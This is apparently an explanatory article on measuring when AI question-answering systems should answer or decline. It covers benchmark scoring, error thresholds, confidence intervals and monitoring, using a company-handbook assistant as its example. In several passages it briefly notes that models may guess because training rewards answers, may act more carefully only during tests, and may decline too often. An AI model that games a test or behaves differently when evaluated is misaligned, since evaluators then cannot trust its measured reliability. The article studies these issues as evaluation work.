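Sakai, Tao and colleagues object that the proposal ignores degrees of uncertainty. A more practical worry is that a stated penalty might change a model's behaviour only during the test. Even then, models don't respond reliably. Zong and colleagues found that a much larger stated penalty barely affected GPT-5 mini's error rate.

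Developers could train models to follow such instructions better, but a model might then guess less when the prompt mentions a penalty and still guess freely when an employee asks about parental leave. A company can partly avoid this by putting the threshold in the assistant's permanent instructions and testing the assistant with exactly those instructions.

#### Would users rather have a guess?

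Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, argued in *The Conversation* in September 2025 that if ChatGPT declined even 30% of questions, people used to confident answers would soon leave it. Xing accepted that caution is worthwhile where mistakes are expensive. The prediction about users leaving may well be right for a general chatbot, and it explains why a developer might knowingly prefer a model that guesses. It applies less to an assistant for a company handbook, because staff who rely on a false answer about leave will blame the company.

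A hedged answer is a possible compromise, and OpenAI recommends partial credit for appropriate expressions of uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as replies to a question about a date. The vaguer reply may be true and good enough for the user, but it gets no credit on a test that accepts only the exact date.

Other hedges only attach a warning to a bad guess. Suppose system B showed its best guess, marked as uncertain, for each of the 500 questions it declines. Based on its forced answers, users would get 26 more right answers and 474 more wrong ones. Few people would find that helpful, even with a clear warning. For the question about leave in Lisbon, the assistant would do better to say that the handbook covers only Porto and offer the Porto policy. An evaluator can count such replies as declines and record separately whether the extra information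 was true.

### Three benchmarks that separate errors from declines

SimpleQA, CRAG and AA-Omniscience all record right, wrong and declined answers, but they combine them differently.

In SimpleQA, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, a language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the grades are used to calculate the F1-style score described in the previous section. On the figures above, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 0.30 and o4-mini 0.24, which reverses their order by accuracy. People often quote only the accuracy from SimpleQA, which doesn't distinguish wrong answers from questions the model didn't attempt.

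CRAG, which researchers at Meta and elsewhere published in 2024, tests systems that search for information before answering. A fully correct answer earns 1 point, a useful answer with minor errors 0.5, a missing answer 0 and a wrong one −1. When a question has a false premise, a system earns the full point for pointing this out and 0 for saying "I don't know".

AA-Omniscience is a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Models must answer questions from memory about business, law, health, software engineering and other fields. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the main score runs from −100 to 100, and a model scores 0 when it gives as many wrong answers as right ones. The main score is therefore the penalty score with L = 1, multiplied by 100.

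| Score | Right | Partly right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CRAG | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| AA-Omniscience | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

CRAG and AA-Omniscience deduct 1 point for a wrong answer, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. By the standards of most workplaces, this still rewards a good deal of guessing.

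Artificial Analysis also reports a *hallucination rate*, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly right answers and declines. Systems A and B would have rates of 83% (490/590) and 19% (120/620). This rate is easy to mistake for the share of answers that were wrong, which is 54% for A and 24% for B.

### Accuracy and net score for current models

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), published in November 2025, reported that only three of the leading models scored above 0. Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. These figures imply that Grok 4 gave about as many wrong answers as right ones and scored about 0, while GPT-5 scored about −10. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead at the time to a low hallucination rate, and the positions of OpenAI and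 xAI mainly to higher accuracy.

The models have improved a lot since, but the two orders still differ. The table shows results for four models on version 1.1 of the test, taken from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (28 October 2026) and the benchmark's leaderboard. The numbers of wrong answers, the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 and the last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from rounded published figures.

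| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Score (L = 1) | If L = 3 | If L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 2 | −130 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 46 | 42 | 29 |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the leaderboard, ten percentage points above Gemini 4 Carbon, but Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score. Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon tied on the score although their accuracy differed by 20 percentage points. For every 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.1 gave 20 more right answers and 20 more wrong ones than Gemini 4 Argon, and these cancel out when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1.

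The leading model depends on L. Claude Fable 5.1 leads if L is below about 0.6, Gemini 4 Carbon leads from there to about 4, and Gemini 4 Argon leads for larger penalties. A company that chose by accuracy would get the model with the most wrong answers of the four. If it chose by the published score, it would get a model that is good for many purposes but perhaps not the best for questions about visas.

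The choice of penalty had mattered in the same way a month earlier, on the previous version of the test. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a score of 43 for GPT-6 Astra and 42 for Gemini 4 Argon. GPT-6 Astra had an accuracy of 63% and a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 50% and 15% for Gemini 4 Argon. If L had been about 1.2 instead of 1, Gemini 4 Argon would have ranked above GPT-6 Astra. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy.

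#### Can a model decline too much?

Gemini 4 Argon answered only half the questions. Someone who checks every answer, or who has nowhere else to look, might reasonably prefer Claude Fable 5.1 for its additional right answers. The score already accounts for this, since a model misses a point for each right answer it withholds, but L determines how much that point weighs against a wrong answer.

Missing knowledge matters less for an assistant that can search. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with relatively little knowledge that seldom invent answers may suit systems with search or other tools, because they can recognise when to look something up. OpenAI makes a similar point with a question in Māori. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can answer that it doesn't understand, whereas one with some knowledge has to estimate its confidence. Still, AA-Omniscience tests whether a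 model can detect gaps in its memory, and doesn't measure the different skill of detecting that a handbook passage covers Porto and not Lisbon.

#### Credit for declining in a headline score

Kalai and colleagues wanted the main scoreboards to change, and a few have started to. Their paper quotes a statement in the 2025 edition of Stanford's AI Index that hallucination benchmarks had "struggled to gain traction". The next edition, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, lists AA-Omniscience among its benchmarks for factuality. Artificial Analysis also includes the test in its Intelligence Index, a widely quoted overall ranking. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience 10% of the total weight and 1 minus the hallucination rate 5%.

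This rewards caution, but the formula has an odd side effect. Suppose Claude Fable 5.1 correctly answered some of the questions it now declines, amounting to 1% of all questions.

1. Its accuracy rises from 68% to 69%, which adds 0.10 points to the index.
2. Its wrong answers stay at 22%, but the responses that are not right fall from 32% to 31%.
3. Its hallucination rate therefore rises from 22/32, or 69%, to 22/31, or 71%, which takes off 0.11 points.

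The model has become more useful and no more misleading, yet its index falls very slightly. For Gemini 4 Carbon, an extra answer raises the index on average if its chance of being correct is above about 58%. This threshold varies between models, as it does with c@1 and F1. Using the AA-Omniscience score in the index would avoid this, because its threshold is 50% for every model.

Developers might also tune their models to this particular test. Artificial Analysis has published some of its questions and keeps the rest private. Across 86 models, scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average, so models have apparently not memorised the public questions. But both sets are written in the style of a test, so the comparison can't rule out that a model is more careful with such questions than with ordinary ones.

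### Reasoning and the ability to decline

Most leading models now reason step by step before they answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that training for reasoning made models worse at declining questions, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. It tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that a model should decline, such as those with unknown answers, false premises or missing details. A carefully written prompt helped but did not solve the problem.

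The incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe is a plausible explanation. Training for reasoning usually rewards a model for giving an answer that a program can check, and if declining gets no reward, the model learns to always answer.

Later results are more mixed. In the Minecraft test by Thakur and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning made models decline less often only under the stricter definition of declining, so part of the apparent harm may come from how reasoning models word their replies. Current reasoning models also decline at such different rates that reasoning alone can't determine how often a model declines.

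The clearest evidence of this comes from a test on Arctic science. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) turned 194 findings from research papers into multiple-choice questions, each with one right option, three wrong ones and "I abstain from answering". They also made a second version of each question, replacing the right option with a fourth wrong one. Eight models, all at high reasoning effort, answered each version three times.

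The table gives the published rates at which the models declined to answer. The shares of right and wrong answers are calculated from those rates and the published precision, and could be off by about a percentage point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Declined, right option removed | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 58% | 42% | 0.2% | 2.1% | 0.298 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 57% | 37% | 6.0% | 8.6% | 0.326 |
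| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 38% | 6.4% | 10.3% | 0.329 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 52% | 48% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.266 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% | 20% | 36.1% | 46.9% | 0.458 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 40% | 19% | 41.3% | 47.5% | 0.438 |
| ChatGPT Astra | 34% | 3% | 63.0% | 74.1% | 0.541 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 21% | 48.5% | 51.0% | 0.408 |

The first three columns of figures cover the original questions, and the models are ranked by their accuracy on them. The last column gives the share of all responses, across both versions of the questions, that were either a right answer or a justified decline. The four models with the lowest accuracy have the four highest scores on this measure. ChatGPT Astra rises from seventh to first, and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol falls from first to seventh.

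The test's design contributes a lot to this reversal. Half the questions had no right option, so a program that always declined to answer would score 0.5 and beat seven of the eight models. But ChatGPT Astra also does best on the original questions alone if each wrong answer loses a point, because it gave so few wrong answers. It would score about 0.31, compared with 0.25 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.15 for ChatGPT 5.6 Sol.

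Wilcox and colleagues were more interested in whether the models detected that the right option was missing. Removing it raised the rate of declining by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for only two models, ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. On these questions, a high rate of declining mainly reflected a general reluctance to answer rather than detection of the missing option.

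For that reason, they count every decline on an original question as a false abstention. This seems harsh, because a model that doesn't know a finding about, say, seabirds on one Arctic coast is right not to guess, even if the correct option is among the choices. Forcing ChatGPT Astra to answer would have shown how many of its declines withheld a right answer and how many prevented a wrong one.

Lack of knowledge could also explain why the models hardly reacted to the missing option. None got more than 58% of the original four-option questions right, and a model that can't work out the right answer can't detect that it is missing. On Kim and Jung's mathematics questions, which models could mostly solve, GPT-5 made a wrong choice only 11.6% of the time when no option was right. In the Arctic test, that rate ranged from 26% for ChatGPT Astra to 98.5% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra. The Arctic questions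 may also contain errors, because language models wrote and checked them and no expert in the field reviewed a sample.

Claude Fable 5.1 declined 36% of the Arctic test questions that had a right option, but at most 10% of the AA-Omniscience questions. The two tests cover different subjects and have different formats. The Arctic test listed declining as an option, while in AA-Omniscience a model has to decline without being offered that option. A company therefore can't assume that a model that declines often on one benchmark will do the same with questions from the company's staff.

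## Choosing the threshold and deciding between two systems

A company has to set the threshold using questions like those its own staff ask. It should decide what counts as acceptable before anyone sees the results, because an evaluator who has seen them can usually find a target that favours the system they prefer.

### Setting the target

The target can be an error penalty, which determines how confident a system must be before it answers, or a maximum error rate among the answers it gives. Geifman and El-Yaniv (*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, 2017) prefer a maximum error rate because the right penalty is often hard to estimate, as when a self-driving car must decide whether to hand control back to the driver. Either target works for a staff handbook.

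*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) has the user choose in advance both the error rate they will tolerate and the chance they will accept that the error rate at the chosen threshold exceeds that limit. A company that sets its limit after seeing B's error rate of 24% may be tempted to decide that 25% is acceptable.

The target can vary with the situation if the company sets the rule beforehand. According to Lenchner's *Knowing what it knows*, Watson normally tried to answer when its confidence was at least 50%. But if it was ahead and could lose only by answering wrongly, it stayed silent however confident it was.

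### How precisely a test measures the error rate

Suppose the company will accept an error rate of at most 20%. B gave 120 wrong answers out of 500, or 24%. For an error rate e measured on n answers, the standard error is

√(e × (1 − e) / n) = √(0.24 × 0.76 / 500) ≈ 0.019.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 3.7 percentage points, so B's true error rate is probably between 20.3% and 27.7%. B does not meet the limit. Even 90 wrong answers out of 500 (18%) would not have been enough to show that it did, because the interval would have reached 21.4%.

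This formula fails when there are few errors. If a system makes no errors, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as though the error rate were known exactly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated data and found that with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which standard statistics software can calculate. For 20 answers without an error, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 16%. For B's 500 answers, the two methods give almost the same interval.

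A company may only need to know that the error rate is below some limit. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no errors in n answers would be 0.95ⁿ. This first drops below 5% at n = 59, so 59 answers without an error are enough to claim, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 5%. Each error raises the number required:

| Wrong answers found | Answers needed to claim an error rate below 5% |
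|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |
| 3 | 153 |

Only answered questions count here. A system that answers half of its questions needs a test of about 118 questions to produce 59 answers.

These calculations also assume that the questions are independent, but a system that misreads the page on parental leave may get all ten questions about that page wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a correction for related questions. On DROP, a test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was about three times the uncorrected one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

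### Why trying many thresholds breaks the claim

The interval for B is valid because its developers set the threshold before the test. If an evaluator tries many thresholds on the same questions and keeps one that passes, that threshold may have passed by luck. Suppose ten thresholds all have true error rates just above the limit and each has a 5% chance of passing. If the results were independent, at least one would pass about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Thresholds tested on the same questions share many answers, so the real figure is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

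The simplest protection is to choose the threshold on one random part of the labelled questions and report the error rate on the other. Questions about the same page should go in the same part. If the error rate on the second part exceeds the limit, the evaluator needs new questions for the next attempt, because adjusting the threshold in response to that result would turn the second part into tuning data.

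#### Correcting for the number of attempts

*Learn then Test* instead makes the correction while choosing the threshold. The evaluator lists the candidate thresholds in advance and, for each one, assumes that the true error rate is above the limit. A threshold passes only if the test results would be very unlikely under that assumption.

Suppose the company tests B at four thresholds, including its original one. The last column gives the chance of seeing so few wrong answers if the true error rate were exactly 20%.

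| Answers given | Wrong | Error rate | Chance if the true rate were 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 14 | 7.0% | Below 0.1% |
| 300 | 33 | 11.0% | Below 0.1% |
| 400 | 66 | 16.5% | 4% |
| 500 | 120 | 24.0% | 99% |

The company accepts a 5% risk of choosing a threshold that breaks the limit. The *Bonferroni correction* divides this risk by the number of thresholds, so each of the four is tested at the 1.25% level. The loosest threshold that passes lets B answer 300 questions.

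*Fixed-sequence testing* is less wasteful. The evaluator tests the thresholds from strictest to loosest, each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure, even if a looser threshold might pass. B passes at 200, 300 and 400 answers and fails at 500, so it can answer 400. The evaluator has to choose the order before seeing the results.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's earlier method, *selection with guaranteed risk*, searches for a threshold by repeatedly halving the range. With 1,000 questions it tries ten thresholds, and allows each a tenth of the total chance of a false claim. A system that makes no errors then needs 104 answers, instead of 59, to support a claim that its error rate is below 5% at one of those thresholds.

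Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, with a model that was wrong 6.5% of the time when it labelled every image. They set a 2% limit on the error rate among the images it labelled and accepted a 0.1% chance of exceeding it. On about 5,000 separate images, the model labelled 84.7% and was wrong on 1.5% of those.

#### Conformal risk control

*Conformal risk control*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced, needs a smaller safety margin but makes a weaker promise. For an assistant tested on n questions, it chooses the loosest threshold at which

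(wrong answers + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the limit.

The guarantee holds on average over all the sets of tuning questions the evaluator might have drawn, so a threshold chosen from one set can still let the assistant exceed the limit.

This formula limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declined. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) applied it this way to Google's Gemini Pro. B answers 12% of all questions wrongly, which is half its error rate on the questions it answers. A system that answered one question in ten and got half of those wrong would be wrong on only 5% of all questions, although its users could not trust its answers.

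The method can't use the error rate among answers instead, because its proof requires a measure that never gets worse as the threshold becomes stricter. In the ten-question example, A's error rate rose from 25% when it gave four answers to 50% when it gave only the two it was surest of.

*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a calculated example in which a recent method fails for this reason. The method used 25 tuning questions and chose the loosest threshold that passed its check for a 20% error limit. The true error rate, averaged over possible tuning sets, was 20.8%, a small excess that nevertheless disproves the method's guarantee.

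*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) repairs the theory by adding an allowance for how far the chosen threshold moves when one question is added or removed. Wang and colleagues start from a threshold they have already shown to be safe and loosen it by a limited number of steps.

This safety means answering fewer questions. With Qwen2.5-32B, a set of common-sense questions and an error limit of 20%, the less cautious version of the new method answered 77.5% of the questions and got 7.8% of its answers wrong. The method it was meant to repair answered almost every question and got 16.0% wrong, which was still within the limit. The paper also reports that versions of *Learn then Test* answered more questions than the new method in 51 of 60 comparisons. For a company with a few hundred labelled questions and a handful of thresholds, *Learn then Test* is simpler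 and less restrictive.

### Guarantees for language models

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, applied the same idea to seven language models. They measured uncertainty by comparing the meanings of ten sampled answers to each question. For each threshold they calculated an upper limit on the error rate among answers, then chose the loosest threshold whose limit was within the target error rate. If no threshold qualified, they declared the target unattainable.

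On the common-sense questions, Qwen2.5-14B was wrong 16.8% of the time when it answered everything. With a 5% limit on the error rate, it answered 66% of the questions and was wrong on 4.4% of its answers, averaged over 100 random splits of the data. Vicuna-7B, which was wrong 41% of the time without a threshold, never qualified for the 5% limit. The company would then know to find a better model or accept a higher error rate.

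A pass calls for extra caution when the system rarely qualifies. Vicuna-13B passed the 5% limit in only 14 of the 100 splits, and its average error rate in those 14 was 5.5%, above the limit. The guarantee limits how often the whole procedure chooses a bad threshold, and it counts every "unattainable" result as a success. If a system passes only a few times, most of those passes can therefore be due to luck without violating the guarantee.

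Dong and Shinnou's theorem does not cover the procedure in their published algorithm. The theorem divides the risk among the thresholds, but the algorithm tests every threshold at the full risk and keeps the loosest that passes. They say they used fixed-sequence testing in their experiments, but that method stops at the first failure, and the published algorithm does not. The average error rates in the experiments still mostly stayed within the limits.

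#### Will future questions resemble the test?

All these guarantees hold only if future questions come from the same source as the tuning questions and the model and its settings stay the same. A threshold tuned on questions the personnel department wrote may not suit the questions new employees type on their phones.

*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) illustrates how much the source can matter. When a Qwen model answered only the 20% of questions it was most confident about, 9.8% of its answers were wrong in English and 35.4% in Arabic. The two tests used different questions, so language may not explain the whole gap. Either way, a company with English-speaking and Arabic-speaking staff would have to check the error rate separately for each language.

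The problem remains with more sophisticated ways of declining. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) trained a separate program to decide whether to show a model's answers. On a set of trivia questions, the program showed more answers than a confidence threshold did, with a lower error rate. But the paper doesn't treat this improvement as evidence that the program would decline reliably on other datasets.

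### Comparing two systems

Each system should first be set to the threshold that suits the company's target, because that is how staff would use it. If 35 of A's 100 most confident answers are wrong and no stricter threshold meets the 20% limit either, A has no acceptable threshold.

The table sets that result beside the comparisons at the original thresholds and at equal answer rates.

| Setting | A | B |
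|---|---|---|
| Threshold chosen for the 20% limit | No threshold passes | 400 answers, 66 wrong |
| Developers' original thresholds | 900 answers, 490 wrong | 500 answers, 120 wrong |
| Same answer rate (50%) | 500 answers, 230 wrong | 500 answers, 120 wrong |

The company should choose B and raise its threshold. The 400 answers come from the tuning questions, so the company still needs to confirm B's error rate on new questions.

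#### The paired bootstrap

When two systems answer the same questions, they tend to find the same ones hard. A *paired bootstrap* uses this to estimate how much the difference between them could vary by chance:

1. List each question with both systems' results.
2. Draw 1,000 questions at random from the 1,000 in the test. Some will come up several times and others not at all. Keep both systems' results for each question drawn.
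3. Recalculate the difference between the systems.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

If the interval excludes zero, chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. The method works for any score, including the error rate among answered questions, even though the two systems may have answered different questions. If some questions are related, the evaluator should draw them in whole groups, such as all the questions about one page.

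*Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) used this method to compare two models on 2,000 shared questions. For other comparisons it treated the results as independent, and noted that this made the intervals wider than necessary.

Accounting for the correlation between the two systems' scores can narrow the interval considerably. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer and the original thresholds, B leads A by 0.34. The 95% interval would be about ±0.07 if the results were independent, but only ±0.05 if the systems' scores on individual questions had a correlation of 0.5. B's lead is clear in both cases, but the narrower interval could reveal a smaller difference. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals, like the simple formula, are too narrow on small tests, so resampling can't make up for a lack of questions.

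The *McNemar test* is an alternative when each result is either right or wrong. It uses only the questions that exactly one system got right and tests whether they are split between the systems more unevenly than chance would explain. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) warns that a significant McNemar result can depend on a handful of questions, so those questions are worth reading. The study also found a negatively worded question that three models got wrong in both Spanish and English with at least 90% confidence, so a 90% threshold would not have stopped those errors.

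### How large a difference has to be

Peñas and Rodrigo used 44 sets of results from the CLEF 2009 evaluation to measure how large a difference between two systems' scores must be to be reliable. They repeatedly drew two separate groups of 250 questions and checked whether both groups favoured the same system. Then they found the smallest difference at which the groups disagreed no more than 5% of the time.

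| Score | Difference needed on 250 questions | Share of comparisons that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.09 | 55.0% |
| c@1 | 0.09 | 58.4% |
| Penalty score, L = 1 | 0.17 | 59.3% |

A difference of 0.09 in accuracy is about 23 questions out of 250. The penalty score needs a difference of 0.17, which is equivalent to 0.085 on the other measures' scale, because it runs from −1 to 1 and they run from 0 to 1. The last column shows that the penalty score separated systems at least as often as the others did.

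At their original thresholds, B leads A by 0.34 on the penalty score and 0.12 on c@1. Both leads are large enough by this standard, even for a test of 250 questions.

Voorhees used much the same method to find the 0.07 difference that the confidence-weighted score needed on TREC 2002's 500 questions. If two systems' scores differ by only 0.05, another set of 500 questions would favour the lower-scoring system about 8% of the time. She could directly test only groups of 250 questions, so she extrapolated to 500. Both studies give rules of thumb from one group of systems, so a paired interval for the two systems being compared is better evidence.

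Small tests often can't settle a comparison. In *MetroLLM-Bench* (2026), which tests models for information kiosks in transit stations, additional training raised a small model's score by 1.97 points on 238 cases. The interval ran from −0.17 to 4.16, so the gain could have been due to chance. On all 955 cases the gain was 1.72 points, and the interval of 0.72 to 2.74 excluded zero.

When many systems are compared, as when many thresholds are tried, one may win by luck. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed a ranking of nine language models and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant after a correction for the 36 possible pairs.

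### After release

A threshold can become wrong even if nobody changes it. When the company adds a Lisbon leave policy to the handbook, some questions that B was right to decline become answerable. If the company changes the Porto policy and the assistant still finds the old page, an answer that used to be right becomes wrong. A new version of the language model may report higher confidence for the same answers, so a threshold of 0.7 would let more wrong answers through.

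The mix of questions can also change. The evaluator can estimate the effect by reweighting the test results, but must notice the change first. If the share of unanswerable questions rose from 30% to 60% and both systems behaved as before on each kind of question, B's answer rate would fall from 50% to 34%. A's would fall only from 90% to 86%, although a much larger share of its answers would be wrong. A steady answer rate is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong, especially for a system that seldom declines.

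#### What to log and review

For every question, the company should log:

- the question and the date
- the top answer and its confidence, even if the assistant declined
- the passages the assistant found
- the threshold and the versions of the model, instructions and handbook
- what the user did next, such as rephrasing the question or emailing the personnel department

These logs may contain sensitive questions, so the company should limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

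Each month, someone should check a random sample of answers and another of declined questions against the handbook. Relying on complaints instead would miss the errors people don't notice. With a sample of 100 declined questions, the estimated share that the handbook could have answered would be accurate to within about 10 percentage points.

In the original test, 48% of the questions B declined were answerable, but its best guess was right for only 5% of them. If the answerable share rises, the handbook may have grown or the search may be failing. If the share with a correct best guess rises to, say, 20%, the threshold may have become too strict.

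| Sign of trouble | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| The answer rate rises or falls | A new mix of questions, or a change in how the model reports confidence |
| Confidence jumps on a particular day | A new model version or new instructions |
| More of the checked answers are wrong | Outdated pages, or a threshold that has become too low |
| More users rephrase questions or send emails | Wrong answers, or too many declined questions |

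Before switching to a new model version, the company should run both versions on the same test questions and choose the threshold again. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also compares two sets of replies from an unchanged model to measure how much the results vary on their own. The test questions need updating too, because a label such as "unanswerable" is correct only for one version of the handbook.

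### What an evaluation report must state

- Where the questions came from, how many were answerable, and who checked
- The error penalty or maximum error rate, and when the company chose it
- How many thresholds and systems the evaluator tried, and on which questions
- For each system, the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and declines, separately for answerable and unanswerable questions
- The answer rate and the error rate among answers, with an interval, on questions that played no part in choosing the threshold
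- The difference between the systems at their chosen thresholds and at equal answer rates, with paired intervals
- Who or what marked the replies, and how often a second marker agreed
- The versions of the model, instructions and documents, and which changes would require a new test
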